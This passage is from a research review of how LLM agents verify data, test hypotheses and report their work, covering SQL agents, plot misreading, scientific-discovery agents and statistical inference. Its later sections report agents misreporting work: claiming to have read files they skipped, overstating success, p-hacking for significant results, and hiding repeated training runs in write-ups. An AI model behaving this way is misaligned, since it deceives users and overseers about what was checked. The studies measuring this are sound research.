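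Most of the models did nearly as well by exploring as they did when told the details, so they seem to have found most of those details themselves. They still got about a third or more of the questions wrong, which suggests that unclear data is only part of the difficulty. Cao and colleagues also argue that stronger models gain more from exploring. That is true of GPT-4o compared with most of the others, but Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which scored highest without exploring, gained only 9.2 and 5.8 points.

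A further experiment removed parts of the column-choosing stage, again on 120 questions. The researchers measured how often the system kept every column that the correct query used:

| Version | Kept every needed column |
|---|---|
| Full system | 77.5% |
| No plan | 72.5% |
| No proposed roles | 63.3% |
| No queries to test the roles | 68.3% |
| No synthesis | 73.3% |
| No roles, queries or synthesis | 55.8% |

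Leaving out the proposed roles hurt the results more than leaving out the queries. An agent that hasn't stated what it expects of a column may not know what to look for. Similarly, BlackSwan worked better when the agent wrote down its suspicions before testing them.

The same experiment also shows a risk of checking. After pruning, but before any agent had looked at the data, the system still had every needed column for 97.5% of the questions. The later steps cut the average number of columns from 383 to 57, but they also threw out a needed column for about one question in five. Some of these losses were probably harmless, because a query can often use another column, such as an ID in place of a name. Still, all 383 columns take up only about 7,000 tokens, so an agent could have kept the doubtful ones with few extra tokens.

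### Keeping several readings open

APEX-SQL's agents test whether a column fits the role proposed for it. Huang, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *ACTS-SQL* that when an agent's first reading of a request is wrong, it tends to patch the failing query without questioning that reading. In one of their examples, a user wants products whose descriptions contain the word "Electronics", but the model assumes that the product type has to be exactly that word. Each time the query fails, the model adjusts the match by changing capitals to lower case or trimming spaces, and it never searches for the word inside a longer description.

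Their system, ACTS-SQL, repairs faulty queries by working through a tree of steps. One tool lists two or three readings of each unclear phrase, and each reading becomes a branch. The agent follows the branch it judges most plausible, inspects column values, runs a query and evaluates the result. If it rejects the result, it goes back and tries another branch. For a request about "overlapping" bookings, one branch counted all the bookings, and another counted only those whose times coincided. After inspecting the column values, the agent dropped the first branch.

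Huang, Song and colleagues tested the system on BIRD-Critic, a benchmark of faulty queries that real users reported, and then removed one feature at a time. The first four rows cover the multi-dialect part of the benchmark, and the last covers a separate PostgreSQL set. The figures are percentages of queries repaired.

| Database language | Full system | No branching | No access to data | No list of readings |
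|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 58.7 | 45.8 | 39.8 | 43.9 |
| MySQL | 64.3 | 36.9 | 32.7 | 27.4 |
| SQL Server | 53.1 | 38.9 | 29.9 | 31.3 |
| Oracle | 33.7 | 20.5 | 21.5 | 25.7 |
| PostgreSQL, separate set | 45.9 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 38.5 |

All three features help everywhere, though by only seven to nine points on the separate set. They are hard to rank because the most useful one differs from row to row.

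Most of the unclear phrases involve intent ambiguity, such as whether the "active users" of a question-and-answer site are those who post or those who answer. The agent also stops at the first branch whose result it accepts, so a wrong reading that produces believable numbers may go unnoticed. Testing every reading of a term like chg is safer, and one short program can do it.

Branching is also slow. ByteDance uses ACTS-SQL in a service that turns questions into queries over computer logs. With GPT-5, it raised accuracy on real user requests from 36.8% to 53.6%, but the average time per request rose from 6 seconds to 219. A simpler critic reached 47.4% in 27 seconds, nearly two thirds of the gain in about a tenth of the extra time. With DeepSeek-R1, ACTS-SQL raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

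### Code and census data

A model has more chances to go wrong in statistical work than in looking things up in a database. *Trusting your LLM* (Dotter and Shao, 2026) describes a test in which the research firm Mathematica gave models 35 tasks using individual records from the American Community Survey, a large US Census Bureau survey. Some tasks required estimates of populations, and others required estimates of the effect of one thing on another. The models either reasoned without running code or wrote and ran Python on the survey data.

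The models did far better with code. According to a companion article by Nigenda, Dotter and Burns (2026), ChatGPT 5.1 got every cause-and-effect task right when it could run code, but not every population estimate. Accuracy on the descriptive tasks ranged from 75% to 92% across models.

The comparison can't separate the value of code from the value of data, because the models that only reasoned had no access to the survey and so couldn't calculate the answers. Mathematica used their results mainly to check whether models had memorized published figures. A fairer test of code would also include models that could see the relevant records but had to do the arithmetic in text.

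Nigenda and colleagues also report that poorly labeled variables and weak documentation made all the models less accurate. The models could run code, but they evidently didn't work out what every unclear label meant.

### When the code runs but the check is wrong

A program can run without errors and still test the wrong thing. Each record in the census survey stands for a number of people, called its weight, which varies from record to record. If a model's program leaves out the weights, it will correctly calculate the average of the records, but that average may be a poor estimate for the population.

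The same can happen with chg. To calculate the change from a year earlier, the model might write code that compares each row with the one 12 rows above it. That works if the file has a row for every month. But if August 2024 is missing, the program compares February 2025 with January 2024 and gets 15.5%, and compares March 2025 with February 2024 and gets −0.5%. The column has 10.0 in both rows, so the model would reject the right reading because of a mistake in its own code. It can avoid this by matching rows by date, and by working out one row separately to check that the program's result matches.

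Blank cells cause trouble because tools treat them differently. Suppose a model counts the rows where chg differs from the yearly change, in a file that runs from January 2024 to March 2025 with chg blank throughout 2024. In SQL, a comparison with a blank is neither true nor false, so an ordinary query skips those rows and reports no mismatches. In pandas, the Python library for tables, a blank normally counts as different from any number, so the same test can report 12 mismatches in 15 rows. The SQL query would also report no mismatches if the whole column were blank, so a model should report how many rows it actually compared, which here is three.

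APEX-SQL has a partial safeguard against blanks and bad samples. When a query returns more than 30 rows, the agent sees the first ten and a summary giving the total number of rows, the number of distinct values and the share of blanks. In the NPM example, though, the agent had asked for only ten rows, so it got no summary.

### Seeing what one expects in a plot

A model can also run the right code and misread the result. Posit, a company that makes data science software, noticed this while building agents that draw and describe plots. *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see* (2025) introduced a test called bluffbench, in which the developers secretly alter a well-known dataset and ask a model to plot it. In one case, they reversed the prices in a diamond dataset so that larger diamonds were cheaper. *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere* (Altman and Couch, 2026)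 reports that none of the three models tested ever described the reversed trend correctly. Claude Opus 4.5 described "a strong positive relationship" between size and price.

The same three models described 85% to 100% of the plots correctly when the columns had neutral names like x and y, so they could read the plots well enough. Altman and Couch also had a second copy of the model describe each plot without seeing the conversation, with instructions to ignore the labels. The copy's descriptions were fairly accurate, but the main model usually doubted or ignored them. The main model therefore discounted text as well as images, and a model that expects one answer might dismiss a printed number in the same way.

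In a milder version of the test, the developers made up new data that contradicted common sense. Asking the model to write a note about the shapes in the plot before interpreting it raised accuracy to 92% on this version, but didn't help with the altered famous datasets.

Newer models have largely overcome this weakness. Posit (2026) reported in June that Claude Fable 5 described 73% of the altered datasets correctly, compared with 9% for the best model from March 2025. Nearly all of Fable 5's failures occurred when a safety filter misclassified the task as sensitive biology and passed it to an older model. Some of the improvement could be due to newer models having read about the test. But models also reliably noticed the reverse trick, in which Posit's developers asked them to transform a dataset and then showed them a plot in which nothing had changed.

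Models do much worse with small oddities. In July, Posit (2026) released a harder test, bluffbench2, in which an agent makes a few ordinary plots and tables before it comes to one with a subtle fault. The fault might be a stuck sensor, two swapped columns, values in different units, or a few points that lie exactly on a line because someone filled in missing data with a formula. A model gets full marks for mentioning the fault unprompted, and half marks for mentioning it when asked what it sees. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash shared the top score of 16%.

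Posit's explanation this time is mainly that the models had trouble seeing the faults in the plots, because they consistently mentioned the same faults when the developers made them a little more obvious. The models also contributed to the problem by sometimes adding a trend line that nobody had asked for, after which they were much less likely to notice the fault. A model can avoid this by plotting the raw points first. A short program could also find some of these faults without a plot, for example by counting how often a sensor repeats the same value, but only if the model writes it to check for them.

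## How scientific-discovery agents test, revise and wrongly confirm hypotheses

Scientific-discovery agents, which developers build to form and test hypotheses with little human help, may run dozens of tests on one question. After each test, they must decide whether to keep, change or drop their hypothesis. They can wrongly confirm it by ignoring results that count against it, or by running so many tests that one seems to support it by chance.

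### What agents do with their results

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. In four domains the agent mostly carries out a known procedure: simulating molecules, building model surfaces for catalyst research, training a machine-learning model, and operating an atomic force microscope. In three others the agent must discover something hidden, such as the structure of a molecule, the ions in a solution or the layout of a circuit. The eighth, planning how to synthesize a molecule, falls in between. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, which date from 2024 and 2025.

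To see how the agents reasoned, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label a sample of the traces in two passes. The first pass marked steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments about evidence, or commitments to an answer. The second linked the steps, for example by connecting a test to the evidence it produced, or evidence to a hypothesis it contradicted. A program then searched the links for patterns. It counted a hypothesis with no link to a test as an untested claim, and a result that led to no later judgment or hypothesis as ignored evidence.

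| Pattern | All traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Made an untested claim | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Revised a hypothesis after evidence against it | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

The 68% in the first row is the share of traces in which the agent ignored at least one result, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. An agent that gathers more results has more chances to be counted, which may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, which performed best and tended to make the most tool calls, also has the highest rate of ignored evidence.

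The 26% is a share of all traces, including those where the first hypothesis was right and needed no revision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o each left a contradiction unresolved in almost a quarter of their traces, which is a more direct sign of trouble.

The labeling may also have missed some reasoning. Claude read each trace in windows of 20 messages and had instructions to leave out any link it was unsure of. If an agent used a result 30 messages later, or used it without saying so, the result would look ignored. Three experts who reviewed 25 traces agreed with 95.7% of the labels, but they were checking labels Claude had already written, which is easier than labeling the traces from scratch. One paragraph of the appendix gives different rates from the rest of the paper, including 88% for ignored evidence. The general pattern is probably right, but the exact percentages are less certain.

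### A contradiction the agent noticed and then dismissed

In one of the annotated traces, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule from its spectra. It suspected an isopropyl ester, which contains two identical CH₃ groups with six hydrogen atoms in total. To check, it simulated that molecule's spectrum. The simulation had a signal from six hydrogen atoms at 1.46 on the spectrum's scale, but the measured spectrum had a signal from only three, at 1.43.

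The agent concluded, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." Two messages later, it submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, on the grounds that simulations are approximate and can contain errors.

The agent had chosen a check that could tell a right hypothesis from a wrong one, and it read the result correctly. Blaming the simulation was a poor excuse, because a simulation might put a signal at 1.46 instead of 1.43, but the number of hydrogen atoms follows from the molecule's structure. Still, scientists can't drop a hypothesis at the first discrepancy, since instruments and simulations are sometimes wrong. An agent that suspects the simulation could test it, for instance by simulating a known isopropyl ester and comparing the result with the ester's published spectrum.

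In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) suggest that training text is partly to blame. Published papers mostly describe what worked, so a model sees few examples of researchers abandoning a hypothesis. They also worry that models will dismiss real anomalies for conflicting with the consensus in that text. Their example is Shechtman, who in 1982 observed a crystal pattern that the accepted theory ruled out. Other scientists were hostile for years, and he received a Nobel Prize 29 years after the discovery.

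Some evidence suggests that records of failure are useful. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which a machine-learning model trained on unpublished failed syntheses chose better reaction conditions than experienced chemists did. But that model was small and specialized, so more records of failure might not have made Claude give up the isopropyl ester.

### Tying each change of belief to evidence

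In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) classified the steps of a newer model, GPT-5.5, in a similar way. They asked it which crystal structure a particular simulator favors for each compound in a family, and what explains the pattern. Over three runs in which GPT-5.5 worked as an ordinary planning agent, 83% of its classified steps were tests and none were explicit changes of belief.

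Their Hypothesis Evolution Protocol gives the agent tools for keeping a permanent record of its hypotheses, and software that enforces some rules:

1. Propose: the agent writes down a hypothesis, an observation that would test it, and the probability that it is true, with reasons.
2. Attach evidence: after a test, the agent attaches the result to the hypothesis, says whether it supports or refutes it, and states a new probability. The software changes the probability only if the agent certifies that the result is trustworthy.
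3. Judge: the software accepts a verdict of "supported" only if the probability is at least 0.8, and "refuted" only if it is at most 0.2. The agent can shelve a hypothesis it can't test further, but has to say why.
4. Refine or merge: the agent can build new hypotheses out of old ones, but not out of ones that have no verdict and no evidence attached.

In one run, the agent gave a textbook explanation a probability of 0.50, and testing brought it down to 0.14. A refined version started at 0.58 and fell to 0.18. The agent initially doubted another idea, but its probability rose from 0.45 to 0.83 after two tests, and the idea became part of the agent's final answer.

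With the protocol, the agent changed a belief after new evidence 78% of the time. The comparison with the planning agent is somewhat unfair, because the researchers counted a change of belief whenever the agent used the protocol's tool to change a probability, and the planning agent had no such tool. They also didn't compare the accuracy of the two agents' conclusions. The protocol clearly does provide a record that shows people why the agent believes something. An agent that kept the isopropyl ester hypothesis would have had to explain, beside the contradicting spectrum, why it still gave that hypothesis a probability above 0.8.

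That assumes the agent attached the spectrum. In one run, the older model GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran computations but never attached any results. The agent also picks the probabilities and certifies its own evidence. No hypothesis that started above 0.7 was ever overturned, and Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may not have tested its favorites severely enough. Merged hypotheses started at 0.81 on average, already above the threshold for "supported".

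The final rules correctly predicted the simulator's preferred structures for compounds the agent hadn't yet examined. These correct predictions support the rules better than the agent's own probabilities do, though the rules may not hold for real crystals.

### Keeping several hypotheses in play

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSCM*, tested whether handling evidence more strictly leads to better answers. Their agent keeps several competing hypotheses, each written as equations that state what influences what. In each round, it looks for an experiment whose result the hypotheses predict differently, records their predictions, and runs the experiment. It then revises the hypotheses that failed, and rejects any revision that fits the new result but contradicts an earlier one.

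The tests used 22 simulated worlds with unusual physical laws. In one, the agent first guessed that the force weakens in proportion to distance. This predicted too strong a force at middle distances, so the agent added a factor to weaken it there. A later correction for short distances gave the agent the true law.

With GPT-5.5, EvoSCM succeeded in 56% of single attempts, compared with 7% for an ordinary agent, and it needed about a quarter fewer experiments. The researchers also removed or changed one feature at a time and scored how well the agent explained each world:

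| Version | Explanation score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 75.1% |
| Equations rewritten freely, without set types of revision | 70.7% |
| One hypothesis at a time | 63.3% |
| Ordinary agent | 51.6% |
| Hypotheses written in prose | 48.2% |
| Experiments chosen at random | 47.5% |

When it chose experiments at random, the system did no better than an ordinary agent. The choice of test therefore seems to matter at least as much as careful record keeping. However, the worlds are artificial, each with a definite law that equations can capture, and experiments are much easier to run in them than in a laboratory.

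### How a search produces false confirmations

An agent that takes every result seriously can still confirm a false hypothesis if it runs enough tests. Scientists often call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least that extreme if there is no real effect. A test of a nonexistent effect therefore comes out significant about 5% of the time. If an agent runs 20 independent tests of nonexistent effects, the chance of at least one significant result is

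$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

If the agent reports only the test that succeeded, readers will think the risk of a false positive was 5% when it was really 64%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Each of the 20 tests then needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less, and the chance of any false positive falls to just under 5%. But the agent has to count every test it ran, including the ones it abandoned.

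The same problem arises when an agent tries to work out what a column means. Suppose it tries 1,000 formulas, each with a 1% chance of matching any given row by coincidence. With one row, about ten wrong formulas will match. With two independent rows, the expected number falls to 0.1, and with three to 0.001. An exact match in three rows is therefore good evidence, even after the agent has tried 1,000 formulas.

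The rows must be independent, and they are not always. In the sales table, chg is 10.0 in both February and March, so a reading such as "a fixed target of 10" would match both rows or neither. An agent may also adjust a formula to fit the data. A formula with two adjustable constants can usually fit any two rows, so matching those rows is no evidence for it.

### Do models search for significant results?

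In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four recent agents simulated data that contained no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol did so 88% of the time, and the highest rate among the four was 98%. An agent that chose one test in advance would have reported one about 5% of the time. The wording of the request encourages agents to search for a significant result, but real users make similar requests.

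Some agents tried to correct for the number of tests they had run, but this didn't work because they had chosen which tests to count after looking at the data.

The agents behaved less consistently on real data. With data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favorable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis. With data on immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its own search, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. An agent's assurance that it didn't search for a particular result is therefore weak evidence.

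Users sometimes ask for such searches directly. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps people analyze A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. Some users asked it to find any seven-day period with a significant result, or a valid-sounding reason to remove an inconvenient date. In a number of sessions, the agent recommended dropping the days with unfavorable readings. Such searches used to take an analyst hours, so people ran fewer of them.

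*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes an experiment in which two coding agents were told to choose, from among defensible analyses, the result that best fitted a hypothesis. The share of estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicted, rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other. Both increases could be due to chance. But the first agent relaxed its standard for calling the hypothesis supported, which a comparison of the estimates alone would not have revealed.

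An agent can wrongly confirm a hypothesis without trying many tests. *Fisher-R1* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.4 noticed a few extreme points in a dataset, ran an ordinary linear regression anyway, and reported a highly significant association that those points had produced. A test based on the rank order of the values, which extreme points affect much less, found no significant association. Correcting for the number of tests wouldn't have prevented the error, because the agent had used the wrong kind of test.

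### Correcting for the search afterwards

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that relies on researchers' ability to rerun an agent from the beginning, which they can't do with a person. The correction doesn't depend on the agent's own account of its search.

Suppose an agent has reported an analysis with a p-value of $u$. The researchers draw many random subsamples of the data and run the agent's code on each. They sort the subsamples by whether the analysis gives a p-value of at most $u$. They then restart the agent on some subsamples of each kind and count how often it chooses the same analysis. From these counts they estimate

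$$\lambda = \frac{P(\text{analysis chosen} \mid p \le u)}{P(\text{analysis chosen})},$$

and the corrected p-value is $u\lambda$. This follows from Bayes' rule. If there is no effect, the chance of a p-value of at most $u$ is just $u$, so the chance of such a p-value given that the agent chose the analysis is $u$ times $\lambda$. For example, if the reported p-value is 0.03 and the agent is twice as likely to choose the analysis when it looks that good, the corrected value is 0.06, which is no longer significant.

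In simulations, this brought the false positive rate down to nearly 5%. But the method takes many runs of the agent, and it can fail for very open requests, because an agent told to "find me something interesting" may rarely choose the same analysis twice. The agent must also describe correctly which analysis it ran, though not why it chose that analysis.

### How POPPER adds up evidence

It would be simpler if an agent could keep testing without raising its error rate in the first place. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system called POPPER for this purpose. They named it after Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that science advances by trying to refute hypotheses. It works in rounds:

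1. A design agent sees the hypothesis, the earlier results, and the names and descriptions of the available data, but not the data. It proposes a test of something the hypothesis implies.
2. A second model rejects the test if it isn't relevant enough to the hypothesis.
3. An execution agent writes and runs the code, and returns a p-value.
4. The system converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier rounds.
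5. If the product reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the false positive rate the user will accept, the system declares the hypothesis confirmed. Otherwise it starts another round, up to a fixed limit.

An e-value is a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when there is no real effect. One can think of it as the payout from a fair $1 bet that an effect exists. Suppose a gambler keeps reinvesting the winnings, and three bets in a row multiply the money by 4, 2.5 and 2.2. The $1 has become

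$$4 \times 2.5 \times 2.2 = 22$$

dollars. For a 5% error rate the threshold is 20, so POPPER would declare the hypothesis confirmed.

This limits false positives because fair bets don't make money on average. If there is no effect, the average final amount is at most $1. The gambler can therefore end up with $20 or more at most 5% of the time, since more frequent wins of that size would alone push the average above $1. Choosing when to stop doesn't raise the average in a fair game, so the agent can check the total after every test and stop as soon as it reaches the threshold.

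POPPER converts a p-value $p$ into an e-value with the formula $e = \kappa p^{\kappa - 1}$, where $\kappa$ is a number between 0 and 1. The values in its worked example fit $\kappa = 1/2$, which gives $e = 1/(2\sqrt{p})$. With this formula, a p-value of 0.05 becomes an e-value of 2.2, and a single test would need a p-value of about 0.0006 to reach 20. Any p-value above 0.25 reduces the total, so if an agent runs test after test on a false hypothesis, the total will usually shrink.

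The worked example tests whether a gene called ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a protein the immune system uses for signaling:

| What the agent tested | p-value | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the gene's protein binds to others in the interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Whether the gene's activity rises and falls with that of related genes | 0.0088 | 2.67 |
| Whether variants that affect the gene also affect the pathway | No result | |
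| Whether rare mutations in the gene go with certain immune traits | 0.00047 | 30.78 |

The arithmetic implies that the failed third test also halved the total, as if its p-value had been 1. The total still passed the threshold, which was 10 because the researchers had accepted a 10% error rate.

### POPPER's results and assumptions

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on three sets of hypotheses, two about genes and one drawn from published research in several fields. To measure false positives, they shuffled the data so that no real relationships remained. The table gives the range across the three sets, for a target false-positive rate of 10%.

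| Method | False positives | Real effects confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 8.2–10.3% | 58.0–63.8% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4–34.0% | 61.0–89.7% |
| POPPER with Fisher's method, an older way of combining p-values | 17.3–31.1% | 65.0–80.0% |
| Ordinary agent (ReAct) | 0.0–7.8% | 1.0–38.3% |

The ordinary agent made few false claims but missed most real effects. Nine computational biologists who worked on one of the gene sets had error and success rates close to POPPER's but took nearly ten times as long. Nine people are too few for a precise comparison.

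The guarantee rests on three assumptions, and in practice an agent satisfies them only approximately.

- If the main hypothesis is false, every effect the agent tests for must be absent too. Otherwise, a real but irrelevant effect will count as support. The relevance check is there to prevent this, but it rated 85% of a sample of proposed tests as strongly implied by the hypothesis, while human raters accepted 77%.
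- The agent must choose each test without having seen the data it will use. The design agent sees only names and descriptions, but the execution agent sees the data and picks a statistical method to suit them, so it could try several methods and report the best. A model may also have read papers about the same public datasets during training.
- The decision to stop must depend only on the results so far.

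The model also matters a great deal. Most of the experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, the false positive rate was 23% on the set from published research and 78% on one of the gene sets. Misinterpreting a p-value was the most common cause of POPPER's failures, accounting for 36% of those the researchers analyzed. Newer models would probably do better, but the mathematics can't correct a p-value that was wrong when it was entered.

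### Held-out data

Another way to limit false confirmations is to hold some data back. The agent searches one part of the file freely, settles on a single hypothesis, and tests it once on the part it hasn't seen. If the hypothesis is false, the chance of a significant result is 5%, whether the agent tried three formulas or 3,000 on the first part.

Splitting the data leaves less of it for each test, which makes real effects easier to miss. If a test on the full file would detect a real effect 80% of the time, the same test on half the file would detect it only about 51% of the time. Gunsilius and colleagues prefer their own correction partly because splitting the data restricts what an agent can do. The smaller sample hardly matters for a question like what a column means, since an agent can easily set aside a few hundred rows from a file with thousands.

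A developer has to split the data before the agent opens the file, because a model can't disregard rows already in its input. The scaffold could keep some rows back and release them only after the agent has written down its formula. BlackSwan's agent lists its doubts before testing them for much the same reason. Held-out rows are also valid for only one test. If an agent fails on them, revises its hypothesis and tries again, it is searching the held-out rows too, and after 20 independent attempts the chance of a false positive is back to 64%.

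Held-out rows share the faults of the file they come from. If a sensor was stuck or a survey left out part of the population, a hypothesis that fits the fault will pass on both the held-out rows and the rest of the file. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* makes the related point that a significant result on a single dataset doesn't verify a claim.

Bisht and colleagues would go further and have researchers register all AI-generated hypotheses in a central repository. Preregistration works best when the data don't exist yet, because with existing data an agent can run the analysis in minutes and then register the hypothesis that succeeded. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) raises this problem for studies that use a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to judge from food diaries whether people ate less. A researcher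 could keep changing the model's instructions until the result was significant. The paper proposes registering the analysis for a model that hasn't been released yet, so that nobody can try it out beforehand.

If someone updates a spreadsheet every month, an agent can also test its guess against the next row. It could write down its formula for chg now and compare the prediction for April 2025 with the actual figure when it arrives.

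## Reporting what was checked and what was guessed

After looking at the sales table, a model still has to tell the user what it found. The sentence "chg is the percentage change on the same month a year earlier" could come from a model that compared every row or from one that made a lucky guess. An honest report lets the user tell the difference, and its wording depends on what the model did:

| Situation | An honest report |
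|---|---|
| Checked and supported | "chg is the percentage change in revenue on the same month a year earlier. I calculated it for the three rows that have a value, and all three match. I don't know whether revenue is net of returns." |
| Checked and undecided | "chg compares revenue either with the same month a year earlier or always with 2024. I calculated both, and they agree in all three rows. A row from 2026 would settle it." |
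| Guessed without checking | "chg is probably the percentage change on the previous month. I'm going by the heading and haven't compared the column with the revenue figures, which might settle it." |
| Checked, and the guess refuted | "chg is not the percentage change on the previous month, as I first assumed. That would be −10.0 for January 2025, and the column has 8.0. I haven't tested other meanings yet." |

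Each report includes its evidence and the questions that remain open, so the user knows what to do next. The last report is useful even without a right answer, because the next person to open the file will probably make the same guess.

An overclaim is a report of work or checks that the trace shows the model didn't do. If a model saw only the heading and wrote the first report in the table, it would be right about chg, but its claim to have calculated anything would still be an overclaim.

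### Claiming to have read everything

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduced OverclaimBench to measure how often agents overclaim. The researchers gave twelve models five jobs, including auditing the security of a billing service, vetting 240 mathematical proofs, and planning a software team's work from 519 documents. Each job came with a set of files to review, in which the researchers had planted one to four defects. The prompt asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review. Most models did each job 20 times, for a total of 1,140 runs across all models.

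The researchers counted a file as read if the output of the agent's tools included at least one line found only in that file. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's final report with the list of read and unread files.

| What the agent did | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and said so | 13.3% | 76.8% |
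| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a full review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of the reports on those runs were misleading because they either claimed a full review or didn't disclose the gap. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof and reported that it had read all 240 in full. In a more honest run, Claude Opus 5 said it had read 74 proofs line by line and called 113 unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

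Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of runs that opened every file. The main cause was unread text: agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read the relevant lines and 1.8% when they hadn't. The false claim didn't cause the misses, but it kept users from knowing that some text was unread. Agents that admitted skipping files missed even more defects, partly because many of their runs were proof reviews, where the defects were hard to spot, but their users knew that the review was unfinished.

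The study's definition of reading is lenient. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol saw at least part of all 240 proofs but only 57% of the lines, and its claim to have read all the proofs did not count as an overclaim. Across the benchmark, agents read every line in only 19.3% of runs. The standard for omissions is stricter. One GPT-5.6-terra report described what the agent had covered but counted as misleading because it didn't mention 25 unopened files, even though the agent had read all four files that contained defects. The narrower figure, which counts only explicit claims of completeness, is 52.8% of the incomplete reviews.

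The figures on misleading reports depend on a model's judgments, but the 67.9% comes directly from the traces. Smyth and colleagues had the model judge each incomplete run eight times, and it gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them. This shows that the model is consistent, but it could repeat the same mistake, and they did not test it against human judges.

The rates also apply only to demanding tasks. The researchers made the file sets large and nested because simpler ones didn't reliably produce overclaims, so a model describing a few columns in a small spreadsheet would probably overclaim less often.

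Getting agents to read more only partly solved the problem. In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required the agent to delegate some of the reading to copies of itself or forbade it from doing so. Delegation cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, and misleading reports fell from 46% of all runs to about 31%. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Perhaps an agent that has skipped only a few files is less likely to notice that it skipped any.

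### False claims about real work

Overclaims about unread files are fairly easy to detect, because a reader can check whether the trace contains the file. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studies a wider range of false and unsupported claims in real conversations between software developers and agents. It sorts 339 claims into eleven patterns in four groups. Some claims belong to two groups, so the groups' shares add up to more than 100%.

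| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent passed 225 tests, sent its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done" |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | An agent added four to-do files to six existing ones and reported a total of 14 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | An agent stated as fact why an audio player was silent, though its tests hadn't isolated the cause |
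| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 8.3% | An agent called new software "deployed and healthy" because of a health check on the old version |

In many of these cases the agent had done real work and the tests had passed, but the report was false because the agent claimed more than the work established.

Yang and colleagues selected cases in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. This helped them identify the disputed claim but left out every error that nobody noticed. Users probably notice a fix that doesn't work more readily than a wrong explanation, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of all false claims than of those in their sample.

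To estimate how common the problem is, they also labeled 435 reports from randomly chosen sessions, whether or not anyone had complained. Of these, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. The sessions come from public projects whose developers chose to log their conversations, so the rate may differ inside companies.

After a user challenged a claim, resolving the dispute took an average of 4.3 more user messages and almost 13 minutes of recorded agent time, though the median time was under six minutes.

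A report can also mislead by leaving things out. The research group Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new method for training models (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). When their ideas didn't work, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance variation would raise their best score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its repeats out of its write-up. Both agents also said little about the existing methods they had drawn on.

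Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. But the write-ups hid how many attempts were made to get the best score, which misleads readers in the same way as an unreported search for significant results.

Passing the checks an agent can see is also weak evidence that it has finished. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, had coding agents build other agents to specification, and found that some builders claimed to have finished when their own records showed otherwise. When builders working from scratch scored at least 90 out of 100 on the sample cases, the agents they delivered averaged 9.9 on new ones.

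### What a flag does for the reader

Flags are useful only if they help readers decide what to trust. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with 210 people and recordings of a puzzle game. In the game, a person describes a piece, and an AI (GPT-4.1) picks one from 24 similar pieces and places it. Participants decided whether to accept each move. Only about 36% of the moves were correct.

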